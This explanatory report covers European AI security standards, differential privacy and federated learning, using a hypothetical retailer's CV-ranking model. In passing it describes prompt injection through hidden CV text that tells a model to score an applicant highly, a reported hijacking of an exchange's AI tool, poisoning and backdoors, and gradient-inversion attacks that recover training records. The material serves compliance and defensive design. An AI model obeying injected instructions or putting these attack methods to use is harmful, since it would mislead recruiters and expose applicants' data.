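The standard deals with such unsolved problems partly by making companies disclose them. If the vendor cannot resolve a threat, it has to tell the chain, and the chain has to tell its recruiters. A recruiter who knows that hidden text can raise an applicant's score has a good reason to read the CV. However, EN 304 223 does not by itself bind a vendor that has not agreed to follow it. The chain has to carry out due diligence on an external provider, but the standard only recommends that the chain make sure the provider complies. The chain could use a contract to require the vendor to follow the standard.

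### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to a Futurism report on Binance's investigation, the attackers had prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking one of Binance's own AI tools.

The provision on permissions is most relevant to the hijacking, because whoever controls a tool can use all the access it has. The inventory should show which systems the tool could reach, and the logs should show what it did there. A tested incident plan should let staff cut off the tool's access quickly. Principle 6 is also relevant because it requires companies to review how they control access to their models, data and programming interfaces.

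These facts do not show whether Binance met any of the provisions. Someone could have hijacked the tool by injecting instructions, stealing an employee's login or altering the tool's configuration, and each would involve a different weakness. The tool's permissions might have been excessive, or they might have been exactly what it needed. If it needed them all, Binance could have met provision 5.1.2-6 and still had a dangerous tool, because the provision limits permissions to those required for the tool's function but does not address whether that function is wise. An outsider would need the permissions and risk assessment from before the theft, as well as the logs, to judge whether Binance met the provisions.

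Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the attack's only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, EN 304 223 could have helped at one stage, but conventional security would have had to handle the rest. For example, staff training on AI threats would not necessarily prepare an employee for a fake job interview.

### Article 15 and its timetable

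Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by outsiders to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider must meet these requirements. This is roughly the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. For the ranking system, the provider is the vendor, but the chain could also become a provider if it modified the system substantially.

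These rules do not apply yet. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated 8 July 2026, postponed the rules, partly because the standards were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices.

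The draft cybersecurity standard went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026. In Germany, people could comment until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result by early December. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027.

Comments from the enquiry on prEN 18282 may not affect its first edition. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up six of their most delayed AI drafts. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they can skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive, and leave any comments for the next version. The announcement does not name the six drafts, but Nannini and colleagues list six main drafts that had not reached enquiry by early 2026, including prEN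 18282, so the faster procedure probably applies to it. A company that found a mistake in the draft in May 2026 might therefore have to work with that mistake until a second edition.

### From circumstances to measures

The contents list in the preview of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), sets out a chain of analysis that ends in security measures. For the ranking system, the vendor might work through it like this:

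1. Circumstances: Strangers can upload CVs. After the chain advertises jobs at a new store, 2,000 arrive in one weekend, and recruiters have little time to read them.
2. Vulnerabilities: The model may follow instructions that it finds in a CV.
3. Threats: An applicant hides text telling the model to give a high score.
4. Risks: The vendor estimates how likely this is and how much harm it would do to other applicants, then decides whether the risk is acceptable.
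5. Measures: The vendor chooses protections, tests them and documents the result.

The draft has separate headings for the links between vulnerabilities, threats and measures, which should make the reasoning easier to check. An auditor could pick a threat and look for the measure that addresses it, or pick an expensive filter and check which threat it addresses.

The chain of analysis is one part of the vendor's wider risk management. The draft supplies methods for finding AI-specific security risks, which the vendor then considers alongside other risks such as discrimination. It does not cover conventional security for servers and networks, so the vendor still needs something like ISO/IEC 27001 for those. An informative annex recommends both an AI management system and an information security management system that takes account of AI.

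#### Five kinds of measure

Article 15(5) calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, where appropriate. The draft has a heading for each of these five under data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. For the poisoned hiring records that favour applicants who mention an obscure training course, the five kinds of measure could be:

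- Prevent: Accept training records only from approved sources, and have a second person review changes.
- Detect: Look for unusual details, such as the name of one course, that strongly predict a high score.
- Respond: Take the affected model out of use and return to an earlier version.
- Resolve: Remove the poisoned records, retrain the model and close the route by which they got in.
- Control: Require a recruiter's decision before anyone is rejected or hired, so that any remaining poison does less damage.

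The draft prEN 18282 uses "control" only for measures that limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack over time. In the ISO standards, a control can be any measure that reduces a risk, so a company that copied its ISO/IEC 27001 controls into the draft's "control" category would misclassify many of them.

The division is useful because companies tend to spend heavily on prevention and find out during an incident that they can't restore an older model. But it fits some attacks better than others. If someone has extracted personal data from a model, the company can stop further queries and retrain, but it can't undo the disclosure.

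The draft gives generative AI much less space. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but its contents list shows only about a page of measures against threats to generative models, compared with about two for data poisoning alone. Some of the general measures will also help, and the final edition may add more. Judging by the contents list, though, a vendor mainly worried about prompt injection will need more detailed guidance from elsewhere.

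Agents may be a larger gap. Nannini and colleagues found that the January 2026 working documents did not reflect recent research on attacks against agents, which came too late for the drafting work. They argue that the Act's requirements already imply that providers must enforce limits on an agent's permissions outside the generative model. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. No court has confirmed these readings of the law, but a provider that waits for a standard to mention agents explicitly would be taking a risk.

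#### Tests

The testing clause covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, leaks of confidential information and exploitation of the model or its algorithm. It also covers composite tests and red-teaming, in which testers act like attackers and can combine several methods. Another heading covers which points in the life cycle trigger a test. A new version of the ranking model would be an obvious trigger.

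For adversarial tests, the draft includes a heading on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. These assumptions can determine the result. A model may withstand testers who see only its scores but fail within minutes against testers who know its parameters. If the vendor reports that its model passed, the chain should ask what the testers knew and how many attempts they had.

The draft also has a heading on acceptance criteria and, according to its scope, will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure works well enough. This would improve on EN 304 223, which requires testing without defining success. But the whole testing clause is under four pages long and has to cover systems as different as CV rankers and medical scanners, so vendors will probably have to set many of the numerical limits themselves.

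#### Justified alternatives

According to the draft's introduction, security techniques are not equally mature or available for every kind of AI. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use other measures if it justifies them in the technical documentation.

If the vendor built its ranking system on a language model from a company that keeps its training data secret, the vendor cannot inspect that data for poisoning. It could test the model for backdoors and limit its output to a score, then document why it could not do more. Without this flexibility, the standard might exclude most companies that build on someone else's model, or require techniques that do not work well.

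The same flexibility could become a loophole, because the vendor writes the justification itself and has an incentive to describe anything expensive as unattainable. The Act also lets providers of recruitment systems assess their own conformity, so an authority might read the justification only after something had gone wrong. The chain should ask to see the justification before signing a contract. A good one would explain which technique the vendor rejected, why it was unavailable, and how the replacement performed in tests.

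### Why ISO standards give no presumption of conformity

According to the European Commission's standardisation request, the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems covers the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and depends on the standard being cited in the Official Journal. The presumption makes a provider's legal position much easier, because an authority that doubts the system's compliance would have to explain what is wrong with it.

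ISO/IEC 42001 has been adopted as a European standard, but the Official Journal has not cited it for the AI Act. Nor has it cited ISO/IEC 27090, which is guidance and so contains no requirements for a provider to conform to. EN 304 223 contains requirements, but it is not a harmonised standard under the Act. According to the European Parliament, there was only one harmonised standard under the Act by October 2026, and it concerned quality management.

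A provider can still use these texts as evidence. For example, it could show an authority its ISO/IEC 42001 risk assessments and its tests against the attacks in ISO/IEC 27090. But the provider would have to demonstrate that this work satisfies Article 15, and the authority could disagree.

prEN 18282 will not help immediately after publication either. The quality management standard was available by 24 July 2026, and its legal effect began on 14 October, almost twelve weeks later. At the same pace, a cybersecurity standard published on 12 January 2027 would gain legal effect in early April. That would leave providers of recruitment systems nearly eight months before the rules apply, which is not long for a vendor that has to redesign its tests and retrain a model.

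### Why Europe wrote its own quality management standard

The one harmonised standard began as prEN 18286. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that it covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires from providers of high-risk AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the published version as the first standard in support of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the date it took legal effect.

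ISO/IEC 42001 already covered the management of AI, and European bodies may turn an international standard into a harmonised one, adapt it, or write a new one. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives the reasons for a new text. It defines quality as compliance with the regulatory requirements, and notes that ISO 9001 also includes what customers expect. Under the draft's definition, a ranking system that discriminates against parents could be of poor quality even if the customer is very pleased with it.

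The two standards also start from different ideas of risk. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk is the effect of uncertainty, and the organisation sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The European draft explicitly addresses harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and these harms still count even if a company's only objective is faster hiring.

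The Act also treats an AI system as a product that must comply when it goes on the market. The European draft therefore covers changes to a system, monitoring after it is sold and the reporting of serious incidents. ISO/IEC 42001 touches on some of these subjects, but its requirements concern the organisation's management system, and companies that only use AI can meet them.

A certified company does not have to start again, because the draft lets providers build its requirements into existing processes, and an annex maps its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. The company can keep its document control and staff training, then add the missing legal steps. It should also check Annex ZA, which lists the legal requirements the standard is meant to cover. The Commission's request links the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15, so a provider should not assume that following a standard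 written for Article 17 proves that its model is secure.

### Separate standards and duplicated work

The case for separate European standards is strongest where the law has specific requirements. The ISO committees write for countries with different laws and had no reason to build their texts around Article 15. A provider could meet every requirement of a general management standard and still not know whether it had complied with the Act. In 2024, CEN and CENELEC's AI committee declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO/IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

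The drawback is that companies have to read several texts on the same attacks. A vendor that sells worldwide may follow ISO/IEC 27090 for its international customers, EN 304 223 because a British or German buyer asks for it, and the final version of prEN 18282 for the AI Act. Its engineers would find data poisoning in all three. They might also have to deal with other EU laws. ETSI is drafting 17 standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, and Nannini and colleagues count eight further sets of EU rules that can apply to AI agents.

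Small differences in wording make the overlap harder to manage. EN 304 223 defines data poisoning as an attack on training data. prEN 18282 adapts a definition from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090 and extends it to data a system retrieves during use. If someone plants a false document in the collection that the chain's chatbot searches, this counts as data poisoning under prEN 18282 but not under EN 304 223. A company that tests only for the narrower kind could wrongly believe it has covered both.

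Still, the texts share much of their technical basis. EN 304 223 refers to the OWASP AI Exchange under ten of its 13 principles, and the Exchange also contributed to ISO/IEC 27090. One well-designed poisoning test could probably provide evidence for all three standards. Most of the duplicated work is in reading the texts, matching their terms and writing separate documentation, which is a greater burden for a ten-person vendor than for a large one. The German version of prEN 18282 costs at least €149.80, while EN 304 223 is free.

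Separate standards would be easier to defend if they had arrived on time. The delays helped postpone protections for people such as the chain's applicants, and trying to catch up may leave known problems in the first editions. CEN and CENELEC argue that the faster process remains open because every draft still goes to public enquiry. But commenting is less useful when the committee can publish before dealing with the comments, especially if the text then carries a presumption of conformity. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent.

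## Differential privacy: limiting what a model reveals about one person

A contract might require that a model not reveal whether a person was in the training data. Engineers cannot prove that they have met this requirement, because even if every known membership inference attack fails, someone may later publish a better one. Known attacks also failed on the Pythia models, whose training included no special privacy protection.

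Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, replaces the absolute requirement with a limit that engineers can calculate. The usual method adds random noise to a calculation so that every possible result is about as likely with one person's data as without it.

### The definition

The general form, as given in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), is:

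Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- M is the randomised procedure, in this case a whole training run.
- D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data. Either can be the one that includes the person.
- S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would complete a certain sentence in a certain way.
- Pr is the probability of getting a result in S, given the random noise.
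- ε (epsilon) limits how far apart the two probabilities can be. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.
- δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare cases that break the limit set by ε.

If ε and δ were both zero, the model could not learn anything from the data. If δ is too large, the guarantee becomes meaningless. NIST's draft guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), gives the example of a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes their data. This procedure can satisfy the definition of differential privacy if δ is greater than 1/n. For the retail chain's 20,000 applicants, 1/n is 0.00005, so δ should be far smaller than that.

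Suppose δ is zero and a rival employer thinks there is a 50% chance that the chain trained its model on a certain CV. Anything the rival observes is at most e^ε times as likely if the CV was in the training data as if it wasn't. The odds can therefore rise from 1:1 to at most e^ε:1, a probability of e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

The same formula limits how many members of the training data an attack can find for a given rate of false alarms:

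| ε | Highest probability, starting from 50% | Most members an attack can find while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks may be much less successful. At ε = 8, the formula allows for near certainty, but attackers may not be able to achieve it.

Testers can check a vendor's claim against the last column. On one dataset, the attack on fine-tuned models described earlier found 19.8% of members at that rate of false alarms. If a vendor claimed ε = 2 for each record and testers reliably got that result, the claim would be false, because ε would have to be at least 3. A failed attack would not prove the claim, which has to be proved from the way the vendor trained the model.

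Later processing, such as compressing or adapting the finished model, does not weaken the differential privacy guarantee as long as it does not use the private data again. Machine unlearning lacks this property, since rounding a model's parameters can undo the unlearning.

Differential privacy does not stop people from drawing conclusions from general patterns. In Near and Darais's example, if a model learns that most people named Joe like pumpkin spice lattes, anyone can guess that a particular Joe does too, even if his data was never in the dataset.

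### Private training, step by step

The standard method for neural networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. In ordinary training, a computer repeatedly takes a batch of examples, calculates how the parameters should change to reduce the average error, and adjusts them slightly in that direction. The calculated direction and size are called the gradient.

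Suppose the chain uses DP-SGD to fine-tune its model for drafting replies on 20,000 applications, one from each applicant:

1. The computer selects a random batch. Each application has a 2.5% chance of being in it, so a batch contains about 500.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each application. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. It clips the gradients, which means shortening any that are longer than a limit, C. If C is 1, it divides a gradient of length 5 by five. A very unusual CV can then have no more influence than C allows.
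4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the total for every parameter. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the result by 500 and updates the model.
6. A program called a privacy accountant recalculates the privacy spent so far. Training stops before the total exceeds the budget.

In symbols, the noisy average gradient is:

g̃ = (1/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + N(0, σ²C²I)]

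Here B is the expected batch size, gᵢ is the gradient for application i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, and N is the normally distributed noise. Clipping prevents any one application from changing the total by more than C, which makes it possible to calculate how much noise is enough.

The simplest way to track total privacy loss is to add up the ε of each step. Ten analyses at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of at most 1. For long training runs, this method gives a bound too large to be useful, since 100,000 steps at ε = 0.01 add up to 1,000. Modern accounting methods give a much lower provable total, partly because any one example is absent from most batches and an attacker does not know which ones include it.

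### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter language model trained from the start with DP-SGD. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) called it the largest openly available model of its kind in *VaultGemma*, and no larger one seems to have appeared since. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (September 2026) still used it to study private pretraining in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*.

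The team used the same 13 trillion tokens of text as for the largest Gemma 2 model. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If we ignore δ, an attacker who starts at even odds can reach at most 88% confidence.

VaultGemma was trained on batches of about 518,000 text sequences because smaller batches would have been overwhelmed by the added noise. The noise multiplier was about 0.61. Across a billion parameters, the noise has a total length of about 0.61 × √1,000,000,000 × C, or roughly 19,000C, where C is the maximum length of a clipped gradient. A batch of 500 clipped gradients can add up to at most 500C, far less than the noise. To make such large batches practical, the team shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens, and training still used 2,048 of Google's AI chips.

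#### A text sequence is not a person

The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, and several short documents can share one. The same document could also appear in the training data up to seven times, with each copy counting separately. The simplest calculation for seven sequences together multiplies ε by seven, giving ε = 14 and raising the attacker's upper limit above 99.999%. That calculation is pessimistic, but the 88% limit still does not apply to a person whose details appear on many web pages.

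Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is slightly larger than one divided by the number of sequences. A procedure that published one random sequence could therefore formally meet the same guarantee. DP-SGD does not publish training sequences, but a buyer would need to know the training method, as well as ε and δ, to rule that out.

#### Memorisation and accuracy

To test VaultGemma for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples from its training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted exact matches and near matches that differed by up to 10%. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every earlier Gemma model they tested that was trained without differential privacy. This is good evidence against routine copying, but the samples covered less than 0.01% of the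 training sequences, and the test did not include membership inference.

VaultGemma is much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size that Google trained without differential privacy. The table gives scores in per cent:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
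| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues concluded that private training produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Part of the gap is probably due to the older Gemma 2 training recipe used for VaultGemma, their privately trained model.

### How a buyer can check a claim

NIST SP 800-226 helps organisations evaluate claims about differential privacy. The December 2023 draft, by Near and Darais, arranges the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid. ε is at the top, the unit of privacy is just below it, and both depend on the layers underneath, such as correct software, security and trust in whoever holds the data. NIST published the final version in March 2025, and co-author Gary Howarth said the changes had made the language more precise.

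If a vendor offered the retail chain a "differentially private" model, the draft would suggest questions like these:

| Question | Answer that should worry the chain |
|---|---|
| What are ε and δ? | A value for ε with no δ |
| What does the guarantee protect? | One document, when applicants may have sent several |
| Which training data does it cover? | Only the data from the last stage of training |
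| Who can see the original data? | Staff or contractors the chain has no reason to trust |
| Which software adds the noise? | The vendor's own untested code |
| What else has the vendor released from the same data? | Exact statistics, or an ordinary model |
| Does the vendor need all this data? | "It's safe to collect, because the model is private" |

A vendor can make ε look smaller by choosing a larger δ. Near and Darais show that the same guarantee can be converted to ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² or to ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. They suggest using δ = 10⁻⁵ for most such conversions and comparing two products only at the same δ.

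To be comparable, products must also use the same unit of privacy. If a taxi company protects each trip separately, its statistics may hide a single journey but still reveal where a regular passenger lives. Near and Darais recommend protecting all of a person's data together by default. *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study that proposes a privacy label for such systems, found that public descriptions still explain the unit and other details poorly.

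The software question matters because small programming errors can break the guarantee. For example, computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small amount of noise added to a very large number can disappear. The draft therefore recommends well-tested libraries. It also warns that a breach of the original data makes the guarantee meaningless, so the chain still needs the access controls in its ISO/IEC 27001 system.

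Vendors cannot be certified against SP 800-226, but Near and Darais hoped it would lead to a standard with specific parameter settings and to certification, which would help buyers who can't check the mathematics themselves.

### Who chooses ε?

No ISO/IEC standard appears to set a value. ISO/IEC 20889, on de-identification techniques, defines only the version of differential privacy without δ. According to OpenDP's *standards and guidance*, neither that standard nor NIST's draft explains how to choose reasonable values. IPEN's *ISO*, a list of ISO privacy standards kept by a network of privacy engineers, includes no published standard devoted to differential privacy. SC 42 is working on ISO/IEC TS 25569, a technical specification for de-identifying machine-learning data, but it is unclear from ISO's catalogue whether the specification will recommend a value.

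Near and Darais report a consensus that ε ≤ 1 gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems have used larger values, up to 20, at which the protection depends much more on the situation.

The organisation therefore has to choose ε. For the chain's reply-drafting model, engineers can show how different values affect the drafts, and the data protection officer can advise on the harm to applicants. The managers who approve the risk treatment plan and accept the remaining risk under ISO/IEC 42001 should make the decision, because an engineer who picks ε alone based on how well the drafts read is accepting a risk on behalf of 20,000 people.

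Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 does not list differential privacy by name, but the chain can add it to its Statement of Applicability as a control of its own. The entry in the treatment plan might read:

- Risk: a rival finds out which of its employees have applied to the chain.
- Control: DP-SGD, with all applications from one person protected together.
- Setting: ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁷, as a total for all versions of the model.
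- Reason: at ε = 1, recruiters had to rewrite most of the drafts.
- Evidence: the accountant's report, the results of membership inference tests, and error rates for different groups of applicants.
- Remaining risk: a rival starting at even odds could reach 88%. The head of recruitment accepts this.
- Review: before any retraining, or if the chain starts using the data for something else.

Retraining every month is a good way to handle deletion requests, but each new model uses more of the privacy budget of everyone still in the data. Twelve models trained at ε = 2 add up to a total ε of as much as 24. To keep the year's total at 2 under simple addition, the chain would have to train each model at about 0.17, which requires far more noise. It could retrain less often, but then applicants' data would stay in the model longer after they asked for deletion. Better accounting can reduce this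 conflict between erasure and differential privacy, but not remove it.

The chain could also compare its choice with those of other organisations. In 2019 Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed a public register of differential privacy settings. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* describes a live version whose prototype covered 21 real systems. *A Community‐Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Howarth, Altman and colleagues, 2025) proposed one hosted by NIST, and Howarth later presented a plan to launch it around August 2026. A register can show which settings are common, but 20 organisations using ε = 10 would not make that setting safe for job applicants.

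### What the noise costs

#### False statements

Private training can make a model produce more false claims. Ramesh and colleagues had models write Wikipedia articles, used another model to split each article into individual claims, and checked these against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, even though it was released before those articles were written.

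A further experiment suggests why. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts.

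Differential privacy is supposed to do some of this, because a fact that appears in only one record may be someone's secret. But the models made things up instead of leaving out what they had failed to learn. The researchers found that the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones.

Perplexity is a common measure of how well a model predicts text. Privately fine-tuned models often had better perplexity than ordinary ones but made more false claims. If a vendor offers perplexity as evidence that privacy protection has not made a model worse, the chain should also ask for a test of factual accuracy.

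For a high-risk system such as the ranking model, this can conflict with Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy. A provider can defend some loss of accuracy, but it would have to measure the loss and explain why it is acceptable.

#### Small groups

Noise affects small groups more. A typical error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 5,000 people but can make a group of 12 disappear. Near and Darais also describe a model trained on US census data to predict what type of housing people live in. It was less accurate for all minority races combined than for the majority at every ε they plotted.

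Clipping can add to the problem, because unusual examples tend to produce large gradients, which it shrinks the most. In the chain's ranking model, a parent's CV with a six-year gap might be one of these examples. The model already ranks these applicants too low, and private training could make that error worse.

Leaving small groups unprotected is not a good answer either because, as Oualha points out, models tend to memorise rare cases, which makes minorities easy targets for membership inference. The people most harmed by the noise may therefore also be those who most need its protection. The chain should measure error rates by group at each ε it considers, and it may have to collect more examples, use a simpler model or not use the model at all.

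#### Cost and security

Separate gradients and very large batches make private training more expensive. Near and Darais say it works best with simple models and very large datasets. A ranking formula with 50 weights needs far less total noise than a language model, so the chain may be able to protect it at a reasonable cost.

Differential privacy can also interfere with security checks. To find poisoned records, the security team might want to log each application's gradient before clipping. That log would fall outside the privacy guarantee, so the chain would have to protect it as carefully as the CVs. Clipping limits how much a single poisoned record can change the model, but it offers little protection against 200 fake applications that all push the model in the same direction.

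### Adding privacy to a public model

A less demanding option is to start with a model that someone else has trained on public text and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning on private data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies this to a model that suggests code to programmers, so that it can learn from a company's private code. Because the model has already been trained on the language, it has less to learn from the private data. Engineers can also train a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. With a million parameters and VaultGemma's noise multiplier, the total length of the noise would be about 610C instead of 19,000C.

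Ramesh and colleagues tested this method on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what the model already knew, but it taught the model less than ordinary fine-tuning did. On new science articles, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 52.1% to 56.1%, while private fine-tuning raised it to 53.6% at ε = 16 and 53.5% at ε = 8.

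This may be good enough for drafting replies to applicants. The chain wants the model to learn a polite tone and the usual structure of a letter, which appear in thousands of examples, and doesn't need it to remember individual applicants. The software can insert the name, job and interview date into each letter. Private fine-tuning would be a poor choice for a system that must learn rare facts from its training data, such as the side effects of an uncommon drug.

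The main objection is that the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Sinha and colleagues warn that the original model may already have memorised personal data from the web, and that private fine-tuning does not erase it. Calling the result "private" can create a false sense of security. An applicant whose CV was on a public website when the original developer collected its data could still find parts of it in the model's output, even if the chain did everything right. The chain's privacy notice should promise protection only for the applications the chain used for fine-tuning, and its supplier checks should cover how the original developer handled the rest of the training data.

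## Federated learning: keeping data local while checking for poisoning

Federated learning trains one model on data from several organisations without collecting the data in one place. It is useful when each organisation has too few examples to train a good model alone. The retail chain, for instance, might receive only 20 CVs a year that contain hidden instructions. It could build a better filter with two other retailers, but none of them wants to send applicants' CVs to a competitor.

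### A round of training

1. A coordinating server sends the current model to the three retailers.
2. Each retailer trains the model on its own CVs, using its own computers.
3. Each retailer works out how much training changed every parameter. This list of changes is its update.
4. The retailers send their updates to the server and keep the CVs.
5. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the shared model, which it sends out again for the next round.

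In symbols, the new model is:

w′ = w + Σ (nₖ/n) · Δₖ

Here w is the old model, Δₖ is the update from site k, nₖ is the number of records at that site and n is the total number of records. A site with more records therefore has more influence.

In FedSGD, each site sends the gradient for a single batch of data. In FedAvg, each site trains for several steps and sends the overall change, so the sites communicate less often.

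Sites can also train a small set of added parameters and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The US National Cancer Institute is funding four centres to do this with MedGemma, a medical language model, according to NCI's *Federated learning* (2026). The centres hope to better match cancer patients with clinical trials.

### What an update can reveal

Keeping the CVs at each retailer removes the risk of a breach at a central database. But each update is calculated from the CVs, and the server can sometimes reverse the calculation to recover CV data.

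Suppose a neuron in the model's first layer reacts to only one CV in a batch. The CV's inputs are 6 (years of experience) and 2 (previous jobs), and the error changes by 0.5 for each unit of change in the neuron's total input. The gradients for the neuron's two weights are then 0.5 × 6 = 3 and 0.5 × 2 = 1. The gradient for its bias, a constant that the neuron adds to its inputs, is 0.5. The server receives these three gradients and divides the first two by the third, which gives the CV's inputs, 6 and 2.

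Usually several records activate the same neuron, which mixes them together. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that separates them. It first recovers each record that is the only one to activate some neuron, then subtracts that record's contribution from the update. This isolates more records, and the attack repeats until no isolated records remain. A server that only observed honest training recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128. An earlier attack that also used a single round recovered about half of a batch of 100, even though the attacker had manipulated the model.

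The new attack needs a FedSGD update and a model whose first layer connects every input to every neuron, so it does not apply directly to many systems. *SPEAR++* (2025), which presents a similar attack, says that it is "poorly understood" when such attacks are a realistic threat. But the retailers' filter could well be vulnerable if its inputs are embeddings of CVs. The server would recover the embeddings, and Morris and colleagues showed that an attacker can often turn the embedding of a short passage back into text.

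### Masks that cancel out

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the total of the updates without seeing any individual update. In a common version, each pair of sites secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask. One site adds it to its update and the other subtracts it.

Suppose each update is a single number. Sites A and B agree on 30, A and C on 12, and B and C on 50:

| Site | Update | Masks | Number sent to the server |
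|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +30 +12 | 44 |
| B | 5 | −30 +50 | 25 |
| C | 9 | −12 −50 | −53 |
| Total | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The server adds the masked values 44, 25 and −53 and gets 16, but it cannot work out the original values 2, 5 and 9. Real systems mask every number in the update and use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so a masked number reveals nothing about the original.

If C lost its connection before sending anything, its masks would be missing and the server would get 69 instead of 7. The sites therefore exchange pieces of their secrets in advance, and the remaining sites can use those pieces to help the server remove the leftover masks.

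The total can still reveal a retailer's update. If A and B share their updates with each other, they can subtract their sum, 7, from the total, 16, to learn C's. The server could estimate C's update if C missed the next round and the other updates barely changed, because the total would fall from 16 to about 7. Masks therefore protect three retailers much less than they would protect a thousand phones.

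Masks may not stop the attack on FedSGD either. If each retailer sends the gradient for a batch of 32 CVs, the total is equivalent to the gradient for one batch of 96, which is within the range where the attack worked. The server might not know which retailer received a CV but could still recover its contents. System designers therefore often combine secure aggregation with differential privacy. *Federated learning*, guidance from the British data protection regulator (ICO), also suggests adding noise and encrypting the connections between the sites and the server.

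### Why hidden updates make poisoning harder to find

Suppose an attacker has taken over site C and changes its update from 9 to 100. With the masks, C sends 38 and the server gets 44 + 25 + 38 = 107. The total may look unusually high, but the server cannot tell whether one site's update was 100 or all three were about 36. It could discard the round, but C could spoil the next one too. Without the masks, the server would have received 2, 5 and 100, which would have shown which site to investigate.

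The server can still test the combined model, which should reveal poisoning that makes the model much worse. A backdoor is harder to find this way because the tests are unlikely to include its trigger.

Running the usual poisoning checks on hidden updates is possible but computationally demanding. Many of these checks sort or compare values, as Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*. Even comparing two hidden numbers takes a lot of computing, because the calculation must not reveal anything about them, for example by finishing early when their first digits differ.

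### Ways to have both

#### Limit the size of each update

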